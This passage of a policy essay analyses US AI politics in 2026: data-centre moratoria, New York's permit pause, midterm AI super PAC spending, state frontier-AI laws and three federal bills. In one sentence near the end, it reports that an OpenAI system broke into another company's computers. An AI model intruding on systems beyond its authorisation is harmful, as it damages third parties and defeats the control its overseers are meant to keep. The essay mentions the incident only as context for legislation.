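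These campaigns have not divided voters by party so far. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported restrictions in ten cities and villages and won in all of them. Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions. However, Newsweek found that data centres were the only AI issue on which party predicted the positions of members of Congress. Voters could later follow their politicians and split by party, as they did on climate change.

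The Netherlands had a similar dispute earlier. In late 2021 the council of the small town of Zeewolde approved a huge data centre for Meta. The national government paused new data centres of that size in February 2022, and a local party that opposed the project won the town's election in March. Meta dropped the plan that summer. The Dutch protesters were mainly worried about farmland and green electricity, so people can stop a data centre without having any particular view about AI.

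### New York's pause

In July New York became the first American state to pause some permits for large data centres statewide. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order applies to data centres that can use at least 50 megawatts. It stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits while another department studies the industry's effects. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline. Projects that need only local approval can go ahead, as can those whose state applications were already complete. The order also exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research.

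There is direct evidence that residents influenced the timing of New York's pause on large data centers. *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul's office said she acted by executive order to meet residents' concerns more quickly. Politicians often claim to be responsive, but CNHI, a newspaper publisher, also described a wave of local restrictions across the state before the order.

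State legislators had already passed a stricter bill on 4 June, by 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill's pause would apply to data centres of 20 megawatts or more, and large data centres would pay separate rates for electricity and water. *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) reports that Hochul had not signed it by the end of August, when about 200 people rallied near Ithaca to urge her to do so. The order may therefore have been a way to satisfy most of the public while giving developers easier terms than the legislature wanted.

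Other states may follow. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data centre permits, then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium until legislators pass rules on water, electricity, air and property rights. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have also called for pauses. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

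### Two readings of the midterms

Critics of the AI industry saw the midterms as a defeat for it. AI super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Leading the Future, a network funded by technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The most it spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

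However, much of the $79 million came from people who wanted stricter rules. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) uses a different tracker and puts total spending at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from safety and populist groups and $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side. Safety advocates and their populist allies outspent the industry in these elections, although safety advocates have usually seen themselves as the poorer side.

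Some of the money for stricter rules came from the AI industry. Public First, the main network supporting them, received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). This makes it hard to treat the spending as a contest between AI companies and the public.

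The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI, had about $15 million of support from Public First, while Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected Bores's views on AI. It shows that $15 million was not enough to make his expertise decisive.

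Newsweek found what looks like stronger evidence that AI hurt Republicans. It had scored every member of Congress from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were boosters. But this means little unless we know how common boosters were among all House Republicans. Suppose 220 of them stood for re-election:

| | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
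|---|---|---|
| If 190 of the 220 were boosters | 13 of 190 (7%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| If 110 of the 220 were boosters | 13 of 110 (12%) | 2 of 110 (2%) |

Being a booster made no difference in the first case, but in the second, boosters were more than six times as likely to lose. Newsweek does not report what share were boosters overall, and we cannot work it out from the average score of 3.64 on data centres that it gives Republicans in Congress. Even the second case would not prove that voters punished boosters for their views on AI, since boosters might have come from more competitive districts. The count was also incomplete, because Newsweek published it the day after the election.

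Gage reports that all 11 candidates targeted by two populist AI groups lost, but this figure has the same weakness. In a landslide, a group can get a perfect record by targeting candidates who were already likely to lose.

On the other reading, AI hardly mattered and Democrats won because voters were unhappy about prices, corruption and President Trump. Cygnal's 1% figure supports this, and Hashim, who wants stronger AI laws, also says AI did not decide most people's votes. But the two readings are partly compatible. Even if AI did not affect the result, the election can change AI policy a great deal, because the winners have views on AI whatever the reason people voted for them. Voters would then have caused the change by choosing those winners, not by pressing for a different AI policy.

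### State laws and the fight over preemption

Congress's best-known vote on AI took place before most of the data centre protests. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that ban from the bill.

The senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, had been negotiating a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. When she withdrew, he no longer had the votes and joined the majority. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also objected. They were defending their own states' powers, so they had reasons to oppose the ban even without letters from voters. Child-safety groups and some conservative activists also applied pressure, but the opposition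 of so many Republican officials probably mattered more.

Congress considered preempting state AI laws again that autumn but left the measure out of the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, though only Congress could override them outright.

Experts shaped California's law on frontier AI more than public pressure did. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, although polls suggested that most Californians supported it. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Their report favoured transparency, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of serious incidents. All three are in SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. Anthropic, a leading AI company, had endorsed the bill.

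New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025. In December, Transformer reported that Governor Hochul was trying to turn it into something like California's SB 53. She signed it after legislators agreed to weaken it, including by cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Hochul later weakened the legislature's plan for data centres too, but she acted on it within six weeks, citing residents' concerns as the reason for moving quickly, compared with six months for the RAISE Act. The difference in subject may partly explain this, since residents can see a data centre and may pay for its electricity, while few knew what was in the RAISE Act. The backlash against AI had also grown between the two decisions, which may be another reason she acted faster.

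In July 2026, Illinois went further than California and New York with a law that requires large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. Protests about data centres had already spread by then, and Illinois later held seven of November's local votes, though none of the seven was about audits. Its legislators could also build on two existing state laws, and audits were already a standard demand among specialists. The timing is therefore weak evidence that public pressure produced the law.

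### The bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
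| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Rules on release | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Models must meet federal standards before release or internal use |
| Republican backers | None | None | One |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas Trahan's June draft with the Republican Jay Obernolte would have done so for three years. Even in July, a summary of their original FRONTIER Act said the bill would avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, Ripon Advance reported.

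Trahan (2026) credits voters, arguing in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that they backed AI guardrails in the midterms and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. Her own change of position is consistent with voter pressure, but the balance of power in Congress is a simpler explanation. In June, Democrats were in the minority, and a limit on state laws was one condition of Republican support. After November, they no longer had to accept that condition.

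Party tactics had also made the June draft harder to pass. Hashim reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms. A party that rejects a bill in June for that reason could offer a stronger one in December without any change in public opinion.

Specialists supplied most of the content of the new bills. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues think this would effectively let it ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI. None of the 41 local measures mentioned this. The public seems to have made AI a safer subject for politicians to legislate on. PauseAI's organisers recommend much the same division of labour between the public and experts.

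Legislators also had reasons other than public pressure to write stricter bills. An OpenAI system had broken into another company's computers that summer, and several AI executives had called for a slowdown in September.

The day after the election, Hashim predicted that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to include tough safety standards, compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models, and narrower preemption. Within a month, all of these had appeared in at least one of three proposals, and preemption of stronger state laws had disappeared from all of them. He forecast the content of the proposals well, but they don't test his prediction that such a bill would pass.

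For that to happen, Democrats must unite behind one bill, win over several Republican senators and get it past Trump. If each of the three steps had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

or about one in three. The true chance could be higher because the steps are connected. A bill with many Republican supporters would be easier for Trump to sign, and Hashim thinks the defeat has made Republicans more willing to oppose him. But Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, point out that very different kinds of Democrats won, with little agreement about AI. Passing a major law by spring would also be unusually fast. The SAFE AI Act, which has the only Republican backer, was still a discussion draft in December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

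### From data centres to frontier models

Anger about data centres could lead to rules for frontier AI by persuading politicians that voters want all AI companies under tighter control. Cygnal's poll gives some support to this. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Public anger could also slow AI directly, because developers need data centres to train their models.

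The direct effect may be smaller than Goldman Sachs's figure of 45% suggests. Suppose an AI company planned to add ten gigawatts of capacity next year, and moratoriums delay 4.5 of them. It still gains 5.5 gigawatts. If its next frontier model needs two, the company can train it on schedule and cut back on cheaper services instead. Restrictions on construction would then reduce the supply of AI to customers before slowing the most dangerous research. Companies can also build in friendlier states or abroad.

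The political effect has a different weakness, because officials can address complaints about data centres without addressing the risks of AI models. If developers paid for their own power stations, used less water and gave towns a share of the profits, many residents would have less reason to object. New York is already writing guidance on how communities can negotiate such benefits. These measures would help residents, but they wouldn't reduce the risk from a model that can hack into other companies.

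Most Americans lost interest in the ozone layer after the ban on CFCs in spray cans, but the campaign groups survived and used the courts to revive the issue. Conserve Ohio and similar groups could play a similar role in AI policy if they come to care about frontier models. Some of their members probably never will, since they joined to protect a particular place.

### How companies and officials have adjusted

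AI companies' two largest political networks spent $50.7 million on primaries in 2026, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. The groups may also have decided that backing likely winners was a better investment, since even an unpopular industry benefits from having allies in office.

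In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In early December he and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Brockman was one of the largest donors to the super PAC Leading the Future, which favors light regulation. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, described some industry leaders' message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

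If a company supported a specific bill that would cost it money, that would be stronger evidence of a change. Hashim expects AI companies to oppose regulation less, both to avoid upsetting the new Congress and to prepare for a possible Democratic president. If he is right, elections will have influenced the companies even though most voters were focused on other issues.

Officials have moved more visibly on data centres. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser, noted that Abbott in Texas and Governor Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania became more sceptical of them as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public resistance, though he had not seen their private polls. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the change did not reliably help or hurt a governor's chances.

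The White House has also changed its position. In August Trump wrote that only communities that wanted to be "backwards and poor" should refuse data centres. By early December a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. This change is harder to credit to public pressure, because few protesters had asked for auditors and officials had serious security incidents to worry about. It looks more like a response to a perceived threat to national security, as the export controls of June were.

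### What 2027 could show

Advocates of mobilising the public should expect Congress to pass binding rules on frontier models even if large AI companies object, and members whose districts had fights over data centres to support those rules more than similar members whose districts did not. Researchers could check the second prediction by matching members on party, winning margin and past votes. If Congress instead passed a law on electricity bills and did not regulate the models, that would suggest public anger was mostly about data centres.

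The case for letting experts lead would be stronger if the new auditors found a serious fault and the government delayed a model because of it, without any public campaign. It would be weaker if the auditors found faults and nothing happened until the press reported them. If legislators dropped technical measures, such as limits on the pace of development, from the final text of a federal law and kept popular ones that did little for safety, the experts' fears about public pressure would look justified.

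Supporters of citizens' assemblies have less to watch for in the United States, where the public hearing required in New York's review is an ordinary consultation. Ireland could be a better test if its government sets up the assembly on AI that a parliamentary committee recommended and says beforehand which decisions the members can influence. A second year without one would suggest that politicians support the idea of an assembly more than they want its results.

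Opponents of stronger public power to slow or stop projects care most about whether the pauses end. New York's study should finish around July 2027 if Hochul's estimate is right, and the Texas legislature has until the middle of the year to pass the rules that Hinojosa wants. If both states then set clear conditions and companies resumed building, a moratorium would look like a reasonable way to make time for a decision. If the study overran, the legislature adjourned without a law and the pauses continued, critics of vetocracy could cite both states as new examples.
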